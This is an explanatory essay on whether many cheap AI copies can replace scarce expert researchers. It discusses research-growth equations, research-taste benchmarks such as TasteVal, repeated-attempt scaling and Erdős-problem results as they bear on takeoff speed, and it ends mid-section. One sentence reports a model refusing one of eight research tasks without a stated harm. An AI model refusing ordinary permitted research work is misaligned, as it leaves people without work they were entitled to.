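# Whether Many Copies of an AI Can Replace a Scarce Expert in AI Research, and How That Affects the Speed of Takeoff

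## The question and the terms it needs

AI research is the work of making AI systems more capable or cheaper to run. AI systems now do a good deal of this work, including writing most of the code at the companies that build them, as Chan, Winter and colleagues note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). A trained AI model can run as a very large number of copies at once, whereas the best human researchers are few. Forecasts of a bootstrapping takeoff, a period of fast AI progress driven by AI systems that help build better AI systems, depend partly on whether many copies of a model can do the work of those researchers when the model is less capable than they are.

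In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026), of the research institute GovAI, points out that the standard economic model of research has an odd implication. Some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. By the same logic, enough copies of a weaker AI equal a stronger AI or a human expert. Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI research. Most people would probably agree about the students, but the claim about copies is harder to dismiss because there can be so many of them and each costs so little.

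### Cheap copies and scarce experts

A trained model is a large file of numbers called weights. A copy, or instance, of the model is one running process that uses those weights, and all copies use the same ones. Producing the weights takes an enormous amount of computing, but a developer pays for that only once. After that, each additional copy requires only the chip time to run it.

Once training ends, the chips that trained the model are free for other work. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate that a developer with enough chips to train a frontier model can probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it afterwards, each producing about ten words a second. They expect the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years.

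Other estimates convert the chips' output into human workdays. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* starts from the roughly 19 trillion tokens (word fragments) that GPT-5 generated each day in late 2025. A person thinking at 380 words a minute would produce about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million workers. But on software tasks, GPT-5 needed 100,000 to a million tokens to do an hour of human work, which lowers the figure to between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two approaches to estimate 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. By comparison, frontier AI companies together employed something like 10,000 people, not all of them researchers.

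Chan and colleagues made a similar calculation for AI research and got about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. They divided 10 trillion tokens a day by the 500,000 tokens that models put out, on average, in research runs of up to eight hours. The token count measures how much the models wrote in a run, not whether the run was worth a good researcher's day, so Chan and colleagues offer the total as a forecast for when models reach expert level at today's running costs. Epoch AI's figure of 7 million similarly applies only to tasks that AI can already do, and people can do many tasks that current AI cannot, however much computing it gets.

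Copies are also getting cheaper. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls five- to tenfold a year for frontier models. A September 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page puts the decline at about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Some of the decline comes from better chips. Tadepalli cites a figure from Gundlach and colleagues that excludes hardware gains, which is about 3.2-fold a year for one test of graduate-level science questions, with a wide margin of error.

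Nothing comparable has happened to the supply of scarce experts, the researchers whose contribution few others can match and whose numbers nobody can raise quickly. Aaron Sines of the recruitment firm Razoroo thinks that 1,000 people in the world, 2,000 at most, can build a large foundation model and bring it into use (quoted by 이 in the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, *저커버그가 직접 뛰었다… 애플·오픈AI 핵심인재 끌어모은 메타*). A headhunter quoted in 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* counts 200 people in all of China who can lead large-scale pretraining, the first long stage in which a model learns from a mass of data. Neither figure is a census, and recruiters have an interest in making talent sound rare. But the pay companies have offered also suggests that these experts are scarce. Meta reportedly offered the head of Apple's foundation-model team more than $200 million over several years. Kahn and Goldman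 (2026) report in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* that Thinking Machines Lab, a startup valued at $12 billion, lost a group of key employees to OpenAI within about a week in January 2026.

Both the Korean and the Chinese articles trace the shortage to the way people acquire the skill. People learn to run a very large training job by running one. That takes thousands of chips, which few firms own, and few people at those firms get to be in charge. Much of what they learn (which data to throw out, which promising experiment went nowhere) never reaches a paper or a code repository. This is a shortage of experience, and the Radford example adds a shortage of talent. The two could have different remedies, since a company can give a model its records of failed experiments more easily than good judgement.

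### The feedback loop

Suppose a company has a fixed stock of chips and a model able to do useful AI research. It runs copies of the model as researchers, and they find better algorithms. Some of these algorithms make models more efficient to run, so the same chips can run more copies. Others make training more efficient, so the same chips can produce a more capable model, and each copy does better work. Either way, the company gains AI research labour without buying chips or hiring anyone, and it uses that labour to find still better algorithms.

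If the loop keeps speeding up with the chips and the human researchers held fixed, the result is a software intelligence explosion. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". He was too certain, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues, because the difficulty of finding improvements may grow faster than the research labour does, or the loop may run short of some input that AI cannot supply.

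A toy example of Eth and Davidson's shows how small a difference can determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of running AI, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, two researchers need three months for the six, four researchers need four and a half months for the eighteen, and progress fizzles out. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, and each later one takes 50% more papers than the one before, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, a little over 1.1 months and so on. Any number of these doublings would fit within eight months, though in reality physical limits would intervene. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, and the outcome depends on whether the number of papers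 needed for each doubling grows faster than the number of researchers, which doubles each time.

Every AI researcher in this example is as good as every other, and progress consists only of having more of them.

### The growth equation

The standard equation for this process comes from work by the economist Charles Jones in 1995. In Tadepalli's notation it is:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of AI technology, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. R is research output, meaning everything human and AI researchers contribute at a given moment. The constant δ only sets the scale.

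The duplication exponent, λ, determines how much progress speeds up when more research is done in parallel. At λ = 1, doubling R doubles the speed of progress. Below 1, the gain is smaller because researchers increasingly repeat one another's work. At λ = 0.5, for instance, it takes four times the research to go twice as fast.

The remaining symbol, β, stands for the difficulty of finding new ideas. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, δ R^λ A^(−β), which falls as A rises unless R rises too. With λ and β both at 0.5, a fourfold improvement in AI technology halves the growth rate, and R has to quadruple to restore it.

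When people do all the research, R grows as fast as companies can hire. The equation includes the feedback loop once R depends on A, because better technology supplies the extra research that further progress needs. If R rises in proportion to A, growth accelerates whenever λ is larger than β.

### Where quality becomes quantity

R is a single number, and calculating it requires adding up the contributions of different kinds of researchers. Suppose Radford contributes 1,000 units of research a month and a first-year student contributes one. Then 1,001 students contribute more than Radford. With any other figures, enough students would still contribute more than Radford, as long as each contributes something. Dividing Radford's contribution by a student's gives a finite number, and any group of students larger than that number contributes more.

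λ does not prevent this, even though a thousand students will surely duplicate one another's work, because the equation raises the total to the power λ regardless of who contributed it. The larger total therefore still produces more. A fairer comparison could apply the duplication penalty only to the students, since Radford does not repeat his own work. With λ = 0.5, it would then take just over a million students to outproduce him, which is far less practical but still a finite number. Radford would be irreplaceable by any number of students only if he did something indispensable to which they contributed nothing.

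For AI, quantity is how many copies run and how fast, and quality is how good each copy's work is. Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion usually convert quality into quantity, and Chan and colleagues do so openly. Their effective research labour grows in proportion to A both when better algorithms let the company run more copies and when they yield a more capable model. This proportionality is nearly arithmetic for extra copies, but for capability it is an assumption, which they call potentially questionable. Forethought similarly counts a gain in capability as a doubling of AI software if it adds as much cognitive output as twice the efficiency would.

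Converting a gain in ability into a number of extra copies is practical because the cost of running a model is much easier to measure than its ability. The conversion does no harm where some number of extra copies would have produced the same results as the better model. The dispute is over whether any such number exists for the things the best researchers do.

Tadepalli's own solution is to split research into tasks, some of which AI cannot do at all, but he concedes that in his model quantity can still substitute for quality within each task.

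### Three candidate answers

One answer is that, as the equation implies, copies can replace the expert, so scarcity stops mattering. If so, a weaker model can produce the same research with more compute, and a company with enough chips would lose little research progress if its best people left. This requires that a great many attempts include some good ideas and that something in the process can identify them, but it doesn't require each copy to be brilliant.

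Another possibility is that copies replace the expert on only some tasks. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of AI agents that can help with only part of the research process because they lack research taste, which is skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from the results. Extra copies then add less and less, because the work that only people can do limits progress. Experts become more valuable until AI learns the remaining tasks, and the speed of takeoff depends largely on how quickly that happens.

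Alternatively, copies may help little until a model itself reaches expert level, at which point the scarcity would end at once. Copying a model as good as Radford works the same way as copying a mediocre one, so the first such model could turn a shortage of experts into a glut. On this view, weak results from large numbers of today's copies would be poor evidence about what comes next. Chan and colleagues lend this view some support in a supplement to their paper, reasoning that if a very large number of mediocre researchers cannot substitute for one genius, a gain in capability is worth more than the proportional rule implies. The flaw in the equation would therefore make forecasts too fast for the years before expert-level AI and too slow for when it arrives.

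How suddenly copies could add to the supply of experts depends on what they cost to run. Eth and Davidson consider the possibility that the first models to match experts will need thousands of seconds of thinking to do what an expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts, which is still more than the 1,000 to 2,000 people in Sines's estimate. If prices kept falling thirteenfold a year, the rate Epoch AI reports, a thousandfold gap would close in a little under three years. If the stock of chips were fixed and only algorithms improved, at 3.2-fold a year, it would take about six years, or less if the AI researchers sped up the work.

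## What a scarce expert contributes to AI research

An AI researcher's work consists roughly of implementation and research taste. Implementation means writing code, debugging it and getting experiments to run. Research taste is judgement about problems, experiments and results. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, divide the work in nearly the same way and expect AI to master implementation first. Code is plentiful as training data and easy to check by running tests, while it takes longer to check whether an experiment was worth running.

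So far they have been right. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude can already match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing what to aim for. If researchers like Radford were scarce mainly because they code unusually well, the scarcity would be nearly over.

Taste is probably harder to pass on to a model than a company's records of past experiments. According to the essay *Research is exploration*, people build taste by running experiments, and it loses value as the frontier moves because the old rules of thumb came from conditions that no longer hold. On that view, giving a model every textbook and expert interview would improve its taste once, by an uncertain amount, and that improvement would then start to become outdated.

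### Why taste works like extra compute

AI companies have fewer chips than their researchers could use for experiments. Experiment compute is the chip time spent on experiments, as distinct from the chip time spent running AIs that do research. Because this compute is limited, every badly chosen experiment takes the place of a better one.

Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives the example of a company that can run ten large experiments at a time. A very good researcher would learn something from two of them, and a star would learn something from three. Adding more very good researchers does little, because they all get the same two insights. The example depends on that overlap. If each of them learned from a different two experiments, a few of them would together learn more than the star.

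*TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) describes taste as a multiplier on compute efficiency for the same reason. Someone who picks the right experiments gets more insight out of the same chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives this a measurable definition. If an expert needs 40 hours on a chip to reach a certain result, a researcher who reaches it in 20 has twice the expert's experimental taste. Doubling taste in this sense is worth as much as doubling the compute for experiments.

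The compute here is serial, meaning that one experiment follows another on the same hardware. Doubling taste therefore halves the time needed to get a result, rather than the number of chips. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but they don't add rounds of learning from one result before planning the next. So having plenty of chips can't fully make up for poor taste.

The multiplier can also mislead if it is read as a rate of exchange. Jaffe and Sherburn compare two researchers by taking the final score of whichever did worse and measuring how soon the other reached it. OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, has a multiplier of 0.07, which means that the expert needed about 7% of o1's chip time to match o1's final result. It does not mean that o1 would match the expert if it had fourteen times as long. Older models like o1 often improved little on their first solution and spent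 the remaining hours adjusting settings, so they might never have reached the expert's score even with more time. Tadepalli's example of the first-year students raises the same possibility.

### How far apart researchers are

For *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends, all current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to imagine their company with everyone as good as its best person, and then with everyone as good as its median person. The friends' median estimate was that research would go 6.25 times as fast in the first case. They attributed a factor of 3.25 to better experiment selection, or research taste. If the factors multiply, taste explains most of the gap, because everything else contributes a factor of about 1.9.

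A real company already employs some top researchers, so replacing everyone with top researchers would give a speedup of less than 6.25x. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume it would give half of that speedup on a logarithmic scale, which is the square root of 6.25, or 2.5x, with a 90% interval from 1.25x to 5x.

All of these numbers are guesses from a few respondents who knew the people asking and have never seen a company of either kind. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 before they saw the answers, which suggests that the figure is not unusual among people close to the field, but this is hardly independent confirmation. They also believe that AI could eventually exceed the best humans at experiment selection by a factor of a thousand or more, because returns don't seem to diminish sharply towards the top of the human range. The survey provides no evidence about what happens beyond that range.

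Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's analysis of a software intelligence explosion, used the survey to check his own model of takeoff. His estimates implied that tenfold more effective training compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) would make AI good enough to speed up research fourfold. He then recalculated this speedup using the survey's figure of 6.25 and a guess by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt about how much effective compute separates a weaker human expert from a stronger one. The result was only 2.2, or 1.5 when he used 2.5 instead of 6.25, as he had first done by mistake. Davidson took the discrepancy as a sign that he may have overestimated how much gains in AI quality speed up research.

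Davidson also responds to the objection about the students. He accepts that perhaps no number of average researchers could match a genius, so he asks instead how many would match someone slightly better than average, which has a believable answer. Suppose one standard deviation of ability is worth three times as many researchers, and tripling the researchers makes progress 1.5 times as fast. He then assumes that every further standard deviation multiplies the speed by 1.5 again. Someone nearly six standard deviations above average would speed research up tenfold and enter the model as about 500 times as many researchers, even if no real crowd of that size could do the same.

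Converting quality into copies is then just a way of counting, and the important assumption is that each step up in ability helps as much as the one before. Davidson acknowledges that his model makes two unrealistic assumptions, that quality converts into copies and that extra copies never stop helping, and he hopes they cancel out. They might, if most of the growth comes from better AI models. A company that ran 500 times as many copies of the same AI would benefit much less than Davidson's model predicts.

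Pay is evidence of what star researchers contribute, since companies put money behind it, but it is an imperfect measure of ability. Epoch AI estimates that stars at the leading companies earn over ten times as much as most of their colleagues, and perhaps over a hundred times as much as an average AI postdoc. But small differences in ability can lead to very large differences in pay. The economist Sherwin Rosen called this the superstar effect. It arises when one person's work reaches a very large market and buyers can't easily make up for lower quality with greater quantity. ChatGPT has nearly a billion users, so a researcher only twice as good as the median could be worth many times the median salary.

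High pay is therefore weak evidence of how much better the stars are. It is some evidence that companies can't easily replace them, because a company that could get the same results from several cheaper researchers would hire those instead. Even this inference is uncertain, since companies also pay for the secrets researchers know, they are racing one another, and, as Epoch AI notes, they may be wrong about how much quality matters.

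### What happens when a star disappears

The best-known evidence on losing a star scientist comes from biology and medicine. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) followed the collaborators of 112 eminent scientists who died prematurely and unexpectedly. The collaborators' quality-adjusted publication rate fell by 5 to 8% and stayed down. The decline depended more on how close their research topics were to the star's than on whether they had worked in the same place, which suggests that they had lost a source of ideas.

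So the stars gave their colleagues something the colleagues could not find elsewhere. This contribution was fairly small, although the figure leaves out the work the stars would have produced themselves.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) later studied whole fields in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*. After a star died, the star's collaborators published less in the field, but people who had never worked with the star published more. These outsiders drew on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. They had apparently been reluctant to challenge the stars while the stars were alive.

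This is evidence that a field can do without any particular star, and that part of a star's apparent importance comes from keeping others out. It is much weaker evidence that numbers can replace talent, because the newcomers were capable scientists with their own ideas. Neither study tested whether a larger group of weaker researchers could have filled the gap. A single company that loses its best researcher also can't count on outsiders coming to fill the gap.

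### Measuring taste in TasteVal

TasteVal, which Jaffe and Sherburn of P-Zero Research released in October 2026, measures taste by having models compete with human experts, rather than by relying on opinions. Jaffe and Sherburn keep its eight tasks secret so that no model can train on the answers. A sample task that isn't part of the test is to choose 500 million tokens from about five billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages, then use them to train a small language model to predict good text in all nine as well as possible.

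Two agents share the work. The Researcher, the model under test, describes an experiment in words. The Coder, always Anthropic's Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the numbers without interpreting them. The Researcher never sees the code, and the Coder refuses descriptions that leave important decisions open. Other models monitor the messages in both directions. Each Researcher runs one experiment at a time and gets 40 hours on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, to use within 120 hours of clock time.

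This arrangement keeps a good programmer with poor judgement from scoring well. It could also have put models that think better when they write the code themselves at a disadvantage, so Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its multiplier was 0.80, against 0.84 with the work divided, which is no real difference.

The human participants were 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They directed the same Coder under the same limits, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results, and each had 4 to 16 paid hours to read about the subject beforehand. At least two people tried each task, and the best attempt on each became the expert baseline. This standard is demanding because a model's average run is compared with the best of about three people. But the experts were not necessarily among the one or two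 thousand people whom companies compete to hire.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models, with six runs per task. Selected results are below, with 95% intervals in brackets. The final score is scaled so that a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the expert baseline gets 1.

| Model | Compute multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 (0.22–0.73) |
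| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |

Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, used experiment compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the expert baseline. A run cost $282 on average, about a thirtieth of the $9,123 for a human attempt. The model refused one of the eight tasks, but comparing results on only the other seven hardly changes the finding. GPT-6 Astra's estimated efficiency was also higher than the experts', but the interval for the ratio includes 1, so it may be no better than they are.

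The 2.3 is partly an inference, because once a model has passed the expert's best score, a direct comparison can only show how quickly it reached that score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compared the newest models with an earlier one, Opus 5.0, and multiplied the result by Opus 5.0's standing relative to the experts. Results also differ between tasks, sometimes by orders of magnitude, which is why the intervals are so wide. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any one model's number.

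### A fast trend and a slow one

Until December 2025, the compute multiplier of the best models doubled about every 14 months. Since then it has doubled about every three months, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 5.0 months. A tenfold improvement would take nearly four years at the old rate and ten months at the new one.

Jaffe and Sherburn located the change by splitting the trend into two lines at each model's release date and finding the split that improved the fit most. The best split was at 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. The exact date is uncertain, since only 48% of resampled datasets put the break there, but most of the rest put it at a nearby release. The faster rate also remained when they changed how they calculated the multiplier or dropped the two newest models. The acceleration on these eight tasks therefore looks real, although it covers less than a year.

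The final scores, by contrast, have doubled about every 14.6 months across the whole period, with no significant sign of acceleration. Between GPT-5 and Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose about nineteenfold while the final score little more than doubled.

A model can match an expert's result much sooner yet finish only slightly ahead, because improvements get harder to find as a run goes on. If the expert spends the last twenty hours gaining a few hundredths of a point, a model that is slightly better throughout can reach the expert's final score in half the time. Which advantage matters more depends on what limits research. The hours saved are valuable to a company short of chip time. The final score is the better guide when progress needs a result that nobody can reach by continuing in the same way, and by that measure the best model is only 14% ahead of the experts.

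Another of Jaffe and Sherburn's tests also points to slower progress. A researcher who can predict how an experiment will turn out doesn't have to run it, so prediction ought to be a central part of research taste. For each of 1,173 experiments, they gave models a description and the earlier results from the same run, and asked them to predict the score. The best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models won't close 90% of the gap until around October 2030.

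### Where the models still fall short

Every TasteVal task has a clear score that the Researcher can check after each experiment. Real research often has no such score, and part of an expert's skill is working out how to tell whether anything has improved. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks and reran two models. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057.

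With four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts could see the score as they worked, so the comparison is unfair to the models, and 0.54 is a lower bound on how Opus 5.0 would do against experts who couldn't see it either. Still, a drop of about half is enough to take a model from slightly ahead of the experts to well behind them. Without the score, Opus 5.0 often looked for public data similar to what it expected in the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly held out part of its own training data, and results on that data often predicted the real score poorly.

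Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model sort 540 submissions by originality into four classes: tuning a known recipe, combining known parts, modifying a part and inventing one. None was classed as inventing a part, and neither was any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs, including failed experiments. Even modifying a part was rare until GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from 2026.

The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned known methods, 72% combined them and 8% modified them. The models' lack of inventions therefore doesn't show that they lack what makes an expert valuable. Forty hours on one chip probably leave little room for invention, or little need for it. The result mostly shows that TasteVal can't be used to distinguish an inventive researcher from one who is very good at choosing among known methods. If people like Radford are scarce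 because of their inventions, the multiplier of 2.3 doesn't measure what makes them scarce.

The transcripts show a more ordinary weakness in how the model ran experiments. The strongest human experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Anthropic's Fable 5.1, which scored above the experts overall, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time, and it seldom gave up on an idea halfway. A supervisor could teach the experts' habits to a doctoral student, and perhaps a developer could teach them to a model.

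More thinking seems to help. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep reasoning between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the experiment in progress had finished. It began writing down numerical predictions before seeing results and listing the conditions under which it would stop a run. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38 at 53% higher cost, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain.

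### Choosing the problem

TasteVal gives every Researcher a problem to solve. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that this leaves out a significant part of taste, which is deciding which problems are worth solving. Their tasks are also small by industry standards, quick to score and require no coordination with colleagues. When they use the three-month doubling in their takeoff forecasts, the predicted takeoff is considerably faster, but they have to assume that the skills they didn't measure improve just as quickly.

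Anthropic gives a reason to think the omission matters less than it seems. Ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. Most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and Claude is already good at that. But somebody has to decide what to make bigger and which failures to work on. Anthropic says that choosing problems, knowing which results to trust and recognising dead ends remain human strengths for now. It also acknowledges that the judgement separating a great researcher from a competent one may not come from more data and compute.

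Models score much lower on the closest available test of problem choice than on TasteVal. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which one experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree on 77%. Opus 5 did about as well as chance, even though it was roughly level with the experts on TasteVal. Designing good experiments for a given problem and recognising a good problem may well be separate skills.

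However, the standard here is other people's opinion, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have succeeded. Before the researchers discussed the proposals, their preferences matched on only 53% of comparisons. Baig and colleagues raised agreement to 77% by having them talk through their disagreements, keeping only strong preferences and dropping pairs with similar scores. Each model's result is also uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. The models may therefore be better than they look, and experts may be worse at choosing problems than their reputations suggest.

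Anthropic has tested a smaller kind of decision, choosing what to do next in the middle of an investigation. It took real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it found a point where the researcher took what turned out to be a detour. It then showed various models only the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

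Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher had chosen badly. Opus 4.5, its best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, from April 2026, did so 64% of the time. Anthropic takes this as an early sign that models are improving at the judgement research depends on, and the comparison between the two models supports that. The results are much weaker evidence of how models compare with people, because the moments were selected for the researcher's poor choices.

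In a footnote, Anthropic reports the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong. The models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Suppose that research consisted entirely of detours and moments like these, and that Mythos Preview won 64% of the time on detours and 20% of the time on the rest. It would make the better choice more often than the researcher only if detours made up more than two-thirds of all moments. A researcher could still gain a lot by taking the model's advice at the right times, but Anthropic identified the detours with hindsight, and a researcher in the middle of one usually doesn't know it.

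## Whether many attempts can match one better researcher

Even if a model has worse judgement than the best researchers, a company can have it make far more attempts than they can. It can set all the copies on one problem and keep the best result, or give each copy its own problem. It can also let one copy think for longer, though in TasteVal the benefit to Opus 5.0 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. People who disagree about what copies are worth often have different uses in mind.

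### Cloning a good researcher

Suppose a leading AI company employs a talented researcher called Ava, and a machine can duplicate her. The company can make n copies of Ava or hire n more engineers. The copies add no new ideas, training or background at first, but this may not hold them back for long, because researchers retrain and come up with new ideas all the time. The pool of talented people is limited, so the more engineers the company hires, the further their average ability falls below Ava's. On this argument, research effort grows roughly in proportion to the number of copies.

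One objection is that a few Avas might be fine, but a large company staffed only by Avas would have all of Ava's blind spots and no one to point them out. Anthropic addressed a similar risk when it set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on a research problem. It gave each copy a slightly different prompt so that they wouldn't all pursue nearly identical ideas.

Twice as many copies can do twice as much research if they work on different problems, even though each equal gain in a model's accuracy on a single task tends to require multiplying the compute. If each copy has a 2% chance of solving its problem, a thousand copies on a thousand problems will solve about twenty, and two thousand copies on two thousand problems will solve about forty. Output keeps doubling with the number of copies only while the company has fresh problems of that kind, because many copies working on the same problem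 can solve it only once.

The argument about Ava is therefore fairly convincing for work that a company can spread over many problems. But Ava is already an expert, so the argument gives little reason to think that weaker copies can or can't replace her. That depends on what repeated attempts at a hard problem can achieve.

### The chance of at least one success

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

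1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. With p at 2% and 100 attempts, that is about 13%, so the chance of at least one success is about 87%. A model that nearly always fails on a single attempt can therefore be quite reliable if it gets enough attempts and there is a way to identify one that worked.

This no longer holds when p is zero. Suppose a model has a 2% chance on half of the problems in a set and no chance on the rest. With 100 attempts per problem it solves about 43% of the set, and no number of attempts will take it past 50%. Its average success rate on a single attempt is 1%, the same as that of a model with a 1% chance on every problem, but the second model would solve over 99% of the set with 500 attempts per problem. The average success rate on one attempt is therefore not enough to predict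 how much repetition will help.

Real problems seem to lie between these two cases. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration by testing the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems. The model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts at each, at least one worked on 56% of the problems. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt, so the weaker model solved more problems than the stronger system when it had more attempts.

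The chance of solving a problem in one attempt differed enormously from problem to problem. If every problem had carried the same 15.9% chance, thirty attempts would have solved more than 99% of them, but 44% remained unsolved after 250. Across several tasks and models, Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems solved kept rising as the number of attempts grew over four orders of magnitude. The share often rose by about the same amount each time the number of attempts was multiplied by a constant, so each further gain took several times as many attempts as the last.

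Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* has a smaller example from mathematics. GPT-5 Pro, an older OpenAI model, solved six of 48 very hard problems in each of two runs, and eight across both. The second run therefore added two new solutions, but it would have added about five if the model had been equally likely to solve every problem.

### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics is well suited to testing repeated attempts because a computer can check a formal proof with very little computation. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's questions on a website, chose the ones that seemed most interesting and difficult out of 652 still open in August 2026. To solve one, a model must prove or disprove it in Lean, a programming language for proofs, and a separate program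 then verifies the result.

Five models made one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. At that rate, Astra's solutions cost roughly $10,000 each, which is cheap for results that would merit a paper in a high-level journal. AI had previously solved perhaps three to five Erdős problems of this calibre, according to Bloom's rough estimate in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

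Epoch AI also gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets or a different agent set-up. Astra's record across all attempts is as follows.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

So Astra solved five conjectures at least once, up from two in the main run. The whole effort cost over $220,000, more than ten times the main run's cost of about $20,000. Even this overstates the benefit of repetition, because Astra had already disproved problem 1 in the main run. Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count that result because it cost $405, so a bigger budget for each attempt would have been enough to add it.

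The results look much like the case in which some problems have a high p and most have a p of zero. Astra succeeded every time on two problems and some of the time on three, and it never succeeded on the others that it tried more than once. But 172 failures are too few to distinguish a chance of zero from a small one. If all those attempts had the same chance of success, that chance is unlikely to have been above about 1.7%. It could still have been 1%, which would give a hundred attempts a 63% chance of at least one success. A failed attempt in the main run cost about $550 at Astra's real prices, so a hundred attempts at each of the 56 problems would cost around $3 million. That is expensive for a benchmark, but far less than AI companies reportedly offer a star researcher.

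The comparison between models matters more for whether copies can replace an expert. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in ten attempts out of ten, while the four other models had one attempt at each and failed. Eight failures are too few to show that the weaker models can't solve these problems. If a weaker model had a 10% chance on one of them, 29 attempts would give it a 95% chance of at least one success. At $300 each, those attempts would cost $8,700, while Astra's successes in the main run cost less than $250. Repetition might let the weaker model match the stronger one, but only at about 35 times the price. Nobody has published this test, and Adamczewski and Bloom leave a systematic study of more attempts and bigger budgets to future work.

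The unsolved problems may also not stay out of reach. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 had solutions, many of them from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. The list doesn't show how much of this came from a better model and how much from more attempts. An earlier OpenAI announcement left a similar gap. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reported that OpenAI's Noam Brown had acknowledged failures on other major problems, but that the company hadn't disclosed how many there were or what they cost.

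### Keeping the best of many attempts

Most results in AI research are better or worse rather than right or wrong. For example, one new training method might be 3% more efficient than the old one, and another 5%. A company can make N attempts and keep the best, a method known as best-of-N selection. Suppose for now that the company has a perfect judge, which always identifies the best attempt.

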